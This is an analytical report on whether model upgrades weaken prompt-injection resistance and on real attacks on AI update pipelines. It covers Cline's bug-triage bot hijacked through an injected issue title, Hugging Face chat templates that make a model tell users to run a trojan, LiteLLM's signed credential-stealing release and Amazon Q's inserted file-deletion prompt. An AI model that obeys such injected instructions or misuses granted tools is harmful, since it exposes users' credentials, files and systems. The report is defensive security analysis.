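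This result comes from one customer's system and was measured by a company that sells such tests, and Zang doesn't say how many test cases there were. The explanation is plausible, but Zang reports no experiment that tests it separately from other possible causes. The customer fixed the problem by filtering the agent's output, restricting its tools more tightly and rewriting the system prompt for the new model, so part of the fall may have come from running GPT-4.1 with instructions written for GPT-4o.

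SplxAI, another security vendor, compared the same two models in more than 1,000 simulated cases because it thought GPT-4.1 lacked a proper safety report. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to an existing system prompt didn't help, so an outdated prompt may not be the whole explanation. However, SplxAI's main result is about misuse by the user, which is a different problem from hostile text in a document.

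An upgrade can also change settings outside the model. Zang notes that Google's adjustable content filters are off by default for newer stable Gemini models, but block content of medium risk and above for others. A developer who never chose a setting could lose these filters just by changing the model's name in the code.

### What developers' own tests show

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table below converts these results to attack success rates, so lower figures are better. The GPT results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Claude results come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is a security company whose benchmark both developers use.

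| Older version | Newer version | Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Known attacks through connected services | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.8% |
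| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 2.09% | 0.41% |

The newer version did better in every row, though the difference in the first is too small to mean much. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan score at the time, but Anthropic placed it between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. A customer who moved from the better of those two would have lost some protection. Google's models are harder to compare because, according to VentureBeat, the Gemini 3 card gave no absolute success rates.

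The figures are reasonably comparable within a row, but not between rows. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three rows, with attack success rates of 0%, 3.77% and 27.0%. The 0% comes from attacks that OpenAI already knew about, while the 27.0% is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. Even the Gray Swan results for Claude and GPT may involve different attacks and safeguards, so they don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is three times as easy to hijack as Fable 5.

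The tests also change. OpenAI has stopped reporting its tests of known attacks through connected services, search and function calls, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but a company that skips several versions may then find no published test that covers both its old model and its new one.

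Customers also don't always upgrade along the path that a developer tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, equivalent to an attack success rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same test as before, this is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% but almost 14 times GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%. A company that switched from Astra to Sol in October, perhaps to save money, would have moved to a newer release with weaker protection.

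### Upgrades that weakened other safeguards

Published regressions are easier to find for other kinds of safety than for prompt injection. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant was worse than GPT-5.1 Instant at resisting users' jailbreak attempts. Some of the errors came from the grading, but the rest appeared to be a real regression on certain illicit requests. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time in simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users.

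SecureBio, an outside tester, found another regression before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant of the model with OpenAI's separate biological safety filters switched off. The variant rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem.

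The most detailed long-term comparison concerns the code that models write. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven model families over three successive versions each. They gave 32 models the same 119 programming tasks, 100 times each, producing 380,800 programs. They checked whether each program worked, then ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

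In every family, the newest main model wrote more code that passed both tests than the oldest one did, but some individual upgrades did worse than earlier models. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated a flaw that lets a program run a user's input as code, but the flaw returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

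De Moura and colleagues found why newer models did worse in one case. When a task called for searching a text, the older models wrote a plain search. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a regular expression, a pattern written in a compact notation. This makes the search more powerful, but an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make the program use up the computer's resources. In Zang's account of GPT-4.1, too, a change that makes the model more capable also gives attackers something new to exploit.

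Code quality is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. Work by Liu and colleagues, summarised by de Moura and colleagues, is somewhat more direct. It found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently improve their resistance to adversarial inputs, and that larger models were not necessarily more robust. In an earlier comparison, Chen and colleagues found both improvements and declines in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023.

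Customers can also cause regressions by fine-tuning a model. De Moura and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that it does so unevenly. For example, a model fine-tuned on polite customer-service conversations might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon but become more willing to help with fraud. This change might not show up in an average safety score. Safety training can have side effects too. Liu and colleagues found that it improved resistance to jailbreaks but made models less robust on classification tasks.

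### Models that change behind the same name

A model can change after a company has tested it, even if its name stays the same. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in its safety document, but both are called GPT-5.6 Sol. A security team that tested the model only in Codex would have missed the version its colleagues were using in ChatGPT.

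These changes are frequent. OpenAI first published safety information about GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update on October 7, and its *Deployment safety* page lists another for Luna dated October 29.

The changes can also be large. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies 83.9% of the time at first, 85.2% after its May update and 96.7% after its June update. Customers had no more control over these improvements than they would have had over a decline. OpenAI's August document gives prompt injection results for the original and May versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, but not for the June version.

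OpenAI's dated documents show customers that a model has changed, and often how it scored. They don't necessarily give customers time to test the new version first, since OpenAI published the August document on the day that version went live. Old scores also go out of date. OpenAI warns that its comparisons with an earlier model may use a later version of that model than the one it originally tested.

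Checking independently is difficult. Zhou and colleagues define what a customer would want to confirm. Let M\* be the model the customer agreed to use and S the system that actually answers. For every input x that the customer sends, the provider should ensure that

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart the two systems' possible answers are and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The customer can send inputs to S but has no separate copy of M\* to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers this problem from the customer's side.

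A partial solution is to run a fixed set of prompts every day and compare the model's answers with saved ones. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider has changed something. The set should include prompt injections, because an update could make the model more likely to follow malicious instructions in a document while barely changing its answers to ordinary questions.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

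Suppose a company runs 200 injections against its old model and the same 200 against the new one. The old model resists 188 (94%) and the new one 142 (71%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.94 × 0.06/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed fall of 23 points, so it runs from 16 to 30 points. Chance is not a reasonable explanation for a fall this large.

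If the new model instead resists 184 of the 200 (92%), the standard error is about 2.5 points. The interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3, so the company can't tell whether the new model is worse. The company would need about 1,250 tests per version to distinguish an observed fall of two points from chance, and about 2,500 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

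This calculation treats the two runs as separate samples, but they use the same attacks, so the company can also check which results changed. The evidence of a fall from 94% to 92% would be clearest if the new model failed four attacks the old one resisted and resisted none that the old one failed. Even then, if changes were equally likely in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight (2 × ½⁴), so this is weak evidence that the overall rate has changed.

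The engineers should investigate those four attacks anyway. A company doesn't need a statistically significant fall in resistance to act on an injection that makes its agent send customer data to a stranger. It should repeat the four attacks on both models, because a model can give different answers to the same input, and then fix any failures that recur.

Two hundred rewordings of ten attacks provide much less information than 200 unrelated attacks, because a model that resists one wording of an attack will probably resist most of the others. The usual formula would make results from the reworded attacks look more precise than they are.

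The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios an agent will meet, the share in which such attacks work could still be as high as about 3/129, or 2.3%. A later version could be noticeably worse and still have a fair chance of resisting every attack in the same test.

### Attackers who adapt to the new version

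Many attacks keep working after an upgrade, which is a good reason to save and rerun them. OpenAI's Gray Swan comparison used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's "arenas" of early 2026, the last of which was in April. Some of them still worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Across the harmful actions tested, the average chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

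A good score on a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, designing attacks for each defence instead of reusing a standard set. They broke most of them, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests. Real attackers can also tailor their attacks to a new model.

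Later work suggests the same. OpenAI says its automated attacker, GPT-Red, can break "nearly all models it is pitted against". In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built an automated search that jailbroke all 36 models they tried, using a small open model on one ordinary graphics card. In the part of the study that counted queries, the search needed a median of 24 per harmful request. It stops as soon as its own automated judge accepts an answer, which probably inflates the success rate. The search also targets a model's refusals rather than its handling of hostile documents.

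The number of attempts and the setting can matter more than the version. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. A company that tested only coding attacks would have missed the risk in the graphical interface.

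Those figures also imply that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time, but even 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. A company comparing two versions should therefore look at the results for each scenario, because the new model could be weaker in one even if the average improves.

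Developers have started to test models against attackers that adapt. In its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let attackers change their approach during conversations with the model, and counted it as robust only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. OpenAI also used fixed prompts, half of which it generated with a separate attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

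A company can run a similar test on a smaller scale by giving an automated attacker the same number of attempts against the old and new models and letting it adapt to each separately. Reusing only the attacks that worked on the old model would favour the new one, because nobody has yet looked for the new model's weaknesses. The fixed suite is still a quicker and more repeatable check for old problems, and it may be enough to catch a drop in resistance like the one Promptfoo measured.

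A failed regression test can show that an update has made a company's system easier to attack in a known way, and the company can then delay the update or add protection. A pass is much less informative, because it shows only that the company found no drop in resistance large enough for its sample to detect, on the attacks it already had and with the prompt and tools it used. If the company later gives the agent access to email, or the provider replaces the model behind the same name, the company has to run the tests again.

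## What attacks on real update pipelines show

In the attacks on AI update pipelines reported so far by companies and researchers, the attackers tampered with software or files used with the model's weights, not the weights themselves. A model can pass every regression test while an altered package or chat template steals its users' passwords. Several victims have published detailed accounts of how the attackers got in and which checks failed to stop them.

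### The bot that sorted Cline's bug reports

In December 2025 the developers of the coding assistant Cline added a bot to their code repository on GitHub to sort "issues" (bug reports and requests that anyone can post). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the bot used Anthropic's Claude to read each issue and could run commands on a temporary computer. An attacker could therefore get the bot to run a program by putting a prompt injection in an issue's title.

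The bot had no permission to publish releases or change Cline's code. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache of files so they don't have to download the same ones repeatedly. An attacker who controlled the bot could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then leave altered ones for the nightly release job to load. That job held the tokens (secret codes that work like passwords) for publishing new versions. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the tokens for nightly test versions could also publish the main product.

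Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't deal with the report until Khan published the details on February 9, and then removed the bot within 30 minutes. Khan's work was a demonstration, not an attack. In a note excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan says the prompt injection test used a copy of Cline's project.

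The real attack came eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had tried to replace all its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed token, which still worked. On February 17 somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The main program was identical to the previous version's, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

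It isn't certain that this person got the token through the bot. Snyk reports suspicious cache failures in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3, before Khan's disclosure. The thief or another researcher may have caused them.

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Cline found no stolen user data, and its audit of every release since December found no other unauthorised version. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless payload. The same weakness had exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which Snyk says has more than five million installs, many of them updating automatically. Cline had replaced those tokens on February 9.

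A scanner run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took almost eight hours to replace it. The scan could have protected nearly everyone if it had been able to block the release.

In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) blames Cline for failing to handle the bug report promptly. Cline had more than five weeks' private warning, and a working process for receiving such reports would have cost less than any scanner.

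### Two models that became dangerous after upload

In November 2026, an attacker uploaded models with harmless templates to Hugging Face and changed the templates a few days later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious models from two accounts.

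One of the accounts, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models on November 22 and 24. They were in the GGUF format, in which the start of the file lists where each block of weights is. The attacker hid a trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer, after the last block. Programs that run the model read only the listed blocks, so they ignore anything after them. At this stage nothing would start the trojan, and anyone who read the chat templates would have found them clean.

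On November 26 the attacker replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker then changed the templates again, so that the command searched all of the user's folders for the model instead of looking in one fixed location. The attacker was apparently fixing a bug, using the same update mechanism as honest developers.

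Fogel and colleagues had already shown in the laboratory that instructions can be hidden in a template. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining such instructions with a program hidden in the same file and activating the instructions days later.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the program the script was meant to install, so the program's purpose is unknown.

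The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27, including 1,946 of Mir2k's models. Düzgün calls these "victims" in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of infected computers is probably far lower than 2,428, because copies downloaded before November 26 contained the trojan but not the instruction to start it, and even with the later template a user had to paste the command into a terminal.

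Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged neither model. In one, the attacker had put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression removed the patterns scanners use to recognise a Windows program. The safetensors format would have prevented this part of the attack, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. It wouldn't have prevented the template change, because safetensors models also have templates.

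Hugging Face disabled all five models within about two days of the template change. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,807 by then. An identical copy of one of timdedid's models remained on Ollama, another model-sharing site. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) identified it by comparing hashes on November 29, when it had 173 downloads. Hashes are a very good way to find other copies of a known malicious file.

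### LiteLLM's malicious release with a valid signature

Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway to more than 100 AI services. It stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so an attacker who breaks into one LiteLLM server may get all the keys stored there.

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists the new protections, which included a separate repository for releases, signed container images and "trusted publishing", which lets an approved pipeline release packages without a stored password. LiteLLM's official pipeline still published another malicious version on October 21.

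*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' final account, which replaces their earlier theory that the attacker had found a token in an exposed server's logs. Many news reports repeated the earlier theory.

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for an internal system that runs AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and the company had given them one that belonged to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation rather than a limited one. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and took the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository.

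The attacker used this access to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. They then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a repository they controlled. They first tried to get the change approved in the normal way, but the approval rules were too strict, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang notes that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, but that would have left more traces in the logs.

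The pipeline then built the attacker's code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out that the release's signature and origin therefore looked correct.

The package was on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Users who had pinned an exact older version were safe, but general names such as "latest" and "main-stable" now pointed to the malicious image, so systems that regularly fetched those names could install it automatically.

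Once installed, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud passwords, browser passwords, the AI keys stored in the gateway and the credentials of coding assistants. It also let the attacker run further programs.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, or almost eight per second over the 103 minutes the release was on PyPI. Park cautions that the figure includes automated copies, so it isn't a count of infected machines. But some of the theft clearly succeeded, because about four and a half hours after the release the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. By October 26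 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Comparing LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the project's public source code would have exposed the compromised release. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the published files with the project's history and found a folder of malware and a line that imported it, neither of which appeared in the public code.

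However, a rule that each release must exactly match its public source would have been hard to use. Four other files differed from the source, and LiteLLM's legitimate releases had the same four differences. Even the code in the commit labelled version 1.107.0 had the version number 1.108.0. A company that automatically rejected every mismatch would have rejected good releases too, and probably would have switched the check off before October. Publishers could make this check much more useful by keeping their releases identical to their source.

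### Amazon Q, postmark-mcp and the Miasma worm

A malicious update can consist of ordinary English. In July 2025 Amazon shipped a version of its Amazon Q coding extension containing a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an outsider had used a GitHub token with too much access to add the text to the project, and that the normal release process had then included it. The version was available for several days, but Amazon said a mistake in the attacker's code had prevented the code from running.

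The publisher of a tool can also turn against its users. An unofficial program called postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The security company Koi reported it about a week later. A company that had carefully inspected an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, so of these cases, this one is the strongest argument for checking later versions too.

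The Miasma worm of June 2026 spread itself to more projects using credentials stolen from each victim. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes three waves, including one on June 1 in which the attackers hijacked the publishing process for 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and released malicious versions with valid attestations. In another, on June 3, they infected 57 more packages and changed how the malware started, which let it avoid scanners that checked only the usual installation scripts.

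In the third wave, the worm added settings files directly to source code. These files control what coding tools such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor do when a developer opens a project, so opening an infected project in one of them could run the malware even if the developer installed no packages. One of the malicious changes also included an instruction to skip the project's automatic checks, which shows that an attacker can avoid a check if the person submitting a change can turn it off.

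On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in under two minutes. Microsoft's account is narrower than some reports, which describe all 73 as compromised. The company told Expert Insights that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and had restored them all after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026). It also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded infected material.

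Microsoft had published its own analysis of the Red Hat attack three days before GitHub disabled those repositories. Expert Insights says the packages' valid signatures helped the malware get past scanners that treat signed packages as trustworthy. Those scanners were wrong to do so, because the signatures showed only that the packages came from Red Hat's pipeline.

### Why none of these attackers changed the weights

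In all of these cases the attackers changed code, prompts or settings, usually to steal credentials. Even the attacks that used malicious models on Hugging Face didn't depend on the models' weights. Düzgün has released a tool that removes the hidden program and the bad template without changing the weights.

Other recent attacks on Hugging Face follow the same pattern. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository that impersonated an OpenAI release in May and contained a script that downloaded malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers a fake Llama model from November whose files were a password stealer instead of weights. An AI agent built it and, in its first test, sent its own secrets to the internet.

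Attackers may prefer malicious code because it gets results faster than poisoned training data. A thief who gets malicious code into a popular package can have working passwords the same afternoon, as the LiteLLM attacker did. The owner's token would have let that attacker do many things, but in the company's internal systems they looked for keys to AI services more than anything else.

The other explanation is that defenders find attacks in the parts they can read. Singh compared text files, StepSecurity noticed a new installation step and Düzgün parsed chat templates. The Hugging Face scan covered repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights in GGUF format, but it searched only for bad templates and data hidden outside the weights. A model with a well-made backdoor in its weights would have passed. The scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, which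 is a minimum rate for the kinds of attack it could recognise.

There is no public case of attackers breaking into a company and replacing its model weights, which is moderately good evidence that such attacks are still rare. If they were common, some should have come to light by now, because criminals make mistakes, as the agent that published its own keys did. Investigators also compare file hashes after a break-in, and a swapped checkpoint would fail that comparison even if nobody could say what was wrong with it.

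The same reasoning doesn't apply well to poisoned training data. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, the company builds the bad checkpoint itself, and the hash matches because the company meant to release that file. So attackers' preferences probably explain most of the pattern among criminals who want money quickly, but we can learn very little from public incidents about a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service, who wants a backdoor for later.

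The pattern could also change quickly. Hodgkinson's January 2026 survey of Hugging Face templates found no malicious ones, but by November two separate attackers were using malicious templates. Credential theft could also lead to attacks on weights. The LiteLLM malware collected Hugging Face tokens, and a thief with the right token could replace a company's published model.

### Which controls would have stopped each attack

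The table below covers four controls separately, including a scan that can hold an update back. "Tighter privileges" includes limits on the publisher's staff and bots as well as on the user's system. "One-day wait" means the user installs an update only after it has been public for 24 hours. The answers apply if the attacker did exactly what they did in reality, but an attacker who expected the control might have tried something else.

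| Incident | Scan at the update | Signature check | Tighter privileges | One-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | Yes. A scanner flagged the new installation step within 14 minutes. | No. Cline didn't yet publish attestations that users could require. | Probably. A bot that couldn't run commands would not have exposed the token. | Yes. Cline replaced the release in about eight hours. |
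| Hugging Face, Mir2k | Yes, if it compared the new template with the old one. Antivirus scans missed the trojan. | No. The account that uploaded the models also changed them. | Not by limiting the model, because the user ran the command. | Probably not. The models were still online the day after the change. |
| Hugging Face, timdedid | Yes, if it examined the template. | No. The attacker was the publisher. | Yes. An agent that can't run commands can't run the script. | No. The models were online for several days. |
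| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Probably. The package contained startup files that were absent from the public source. | No. The official pipeline signed it. | Yes. A limited token could not have changed the release pipeline. | Yes. LiteLLM removed everything in under three hours. |
| Amazon Q | Perhaps. A comparison would show the new prompt, but a malware scanner might ignore plain English. | No. It was an official release. | Yes. A narrower token would have kept the outsider's text out. | No. It was available for several days. |
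| postmark-mcp | Perhaps. A comparison would show the new line, but sending email was the tool's job. | No. The usual author published it. | Partly. A mail server that allowed only approved recipients would have blocked the hidden copies. | No. Koi reported it after about a week. |
| Miasma's npm packages | Sometimes. Some scanners trusted the signature or checked only the usual scripts. | No. The attestations were valid. | Partly. With fewer credentials in reach, the worm would have spread more slowly. | Probably for the first wave, which Microsoft had analysed by the next day. |

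The signature column understates the value of signing. When a signature check works, the attacker's file fails to install and there is usually no incident to report, so a list of successful attacks leaves out most of the cases where signing helped. Cline is the clearest example of that value. Its releases now carry attestations and it no longer keeps a permanent npm token, so a thief could not repeat the February attack in the same way. At LiteLLM, strict approval rules forced the attacker to use the owner's token more openly, though nobody noticed in time.

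Tighter privileges would have helped in most of the cases, but the publisher has to do much of that work. LiteLLM's customers, for example, could not choose which token the company gave its agents. They could still have limited the damage with a firewall. A gateway needs to contact only a short list of AI providers and internal systems, so blocking every other address would have stopped the malware from uploading the stolen keys. For the same reason, LiteLLM told users to assume theft if the affected computer had internet access.

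A one-day wait would have worked against the two attacks that publishers fixed within hours, and probably against Miasma's first wave. But waiting also carried a risk in October. Park notes that LiteLLM told public users to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier while it was already sending paying customers a release that fixed a separate vulnerability. The company planned to disclose that vulnerability on October 27, and anyone still using the old version after that date would have been running software with a published flaw.

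The table also leaves out a much simpler precaution, canceling a credential as soon as it may have leaked. Cline tried to replace an exposed token but left the old one active for another eight days, and LiteLLM left a master key active for four and a half months before the attacker used it. In the Miasma case, NSFOCUS says the account used to attack one of Microsoft's projects on June 5 had already been compromised on May 19. Either Microsoft hadn't replaced the account's token in those 17 days, or the worm had stolen the new one. Cline now tests each old credential to make sure it no longer works.
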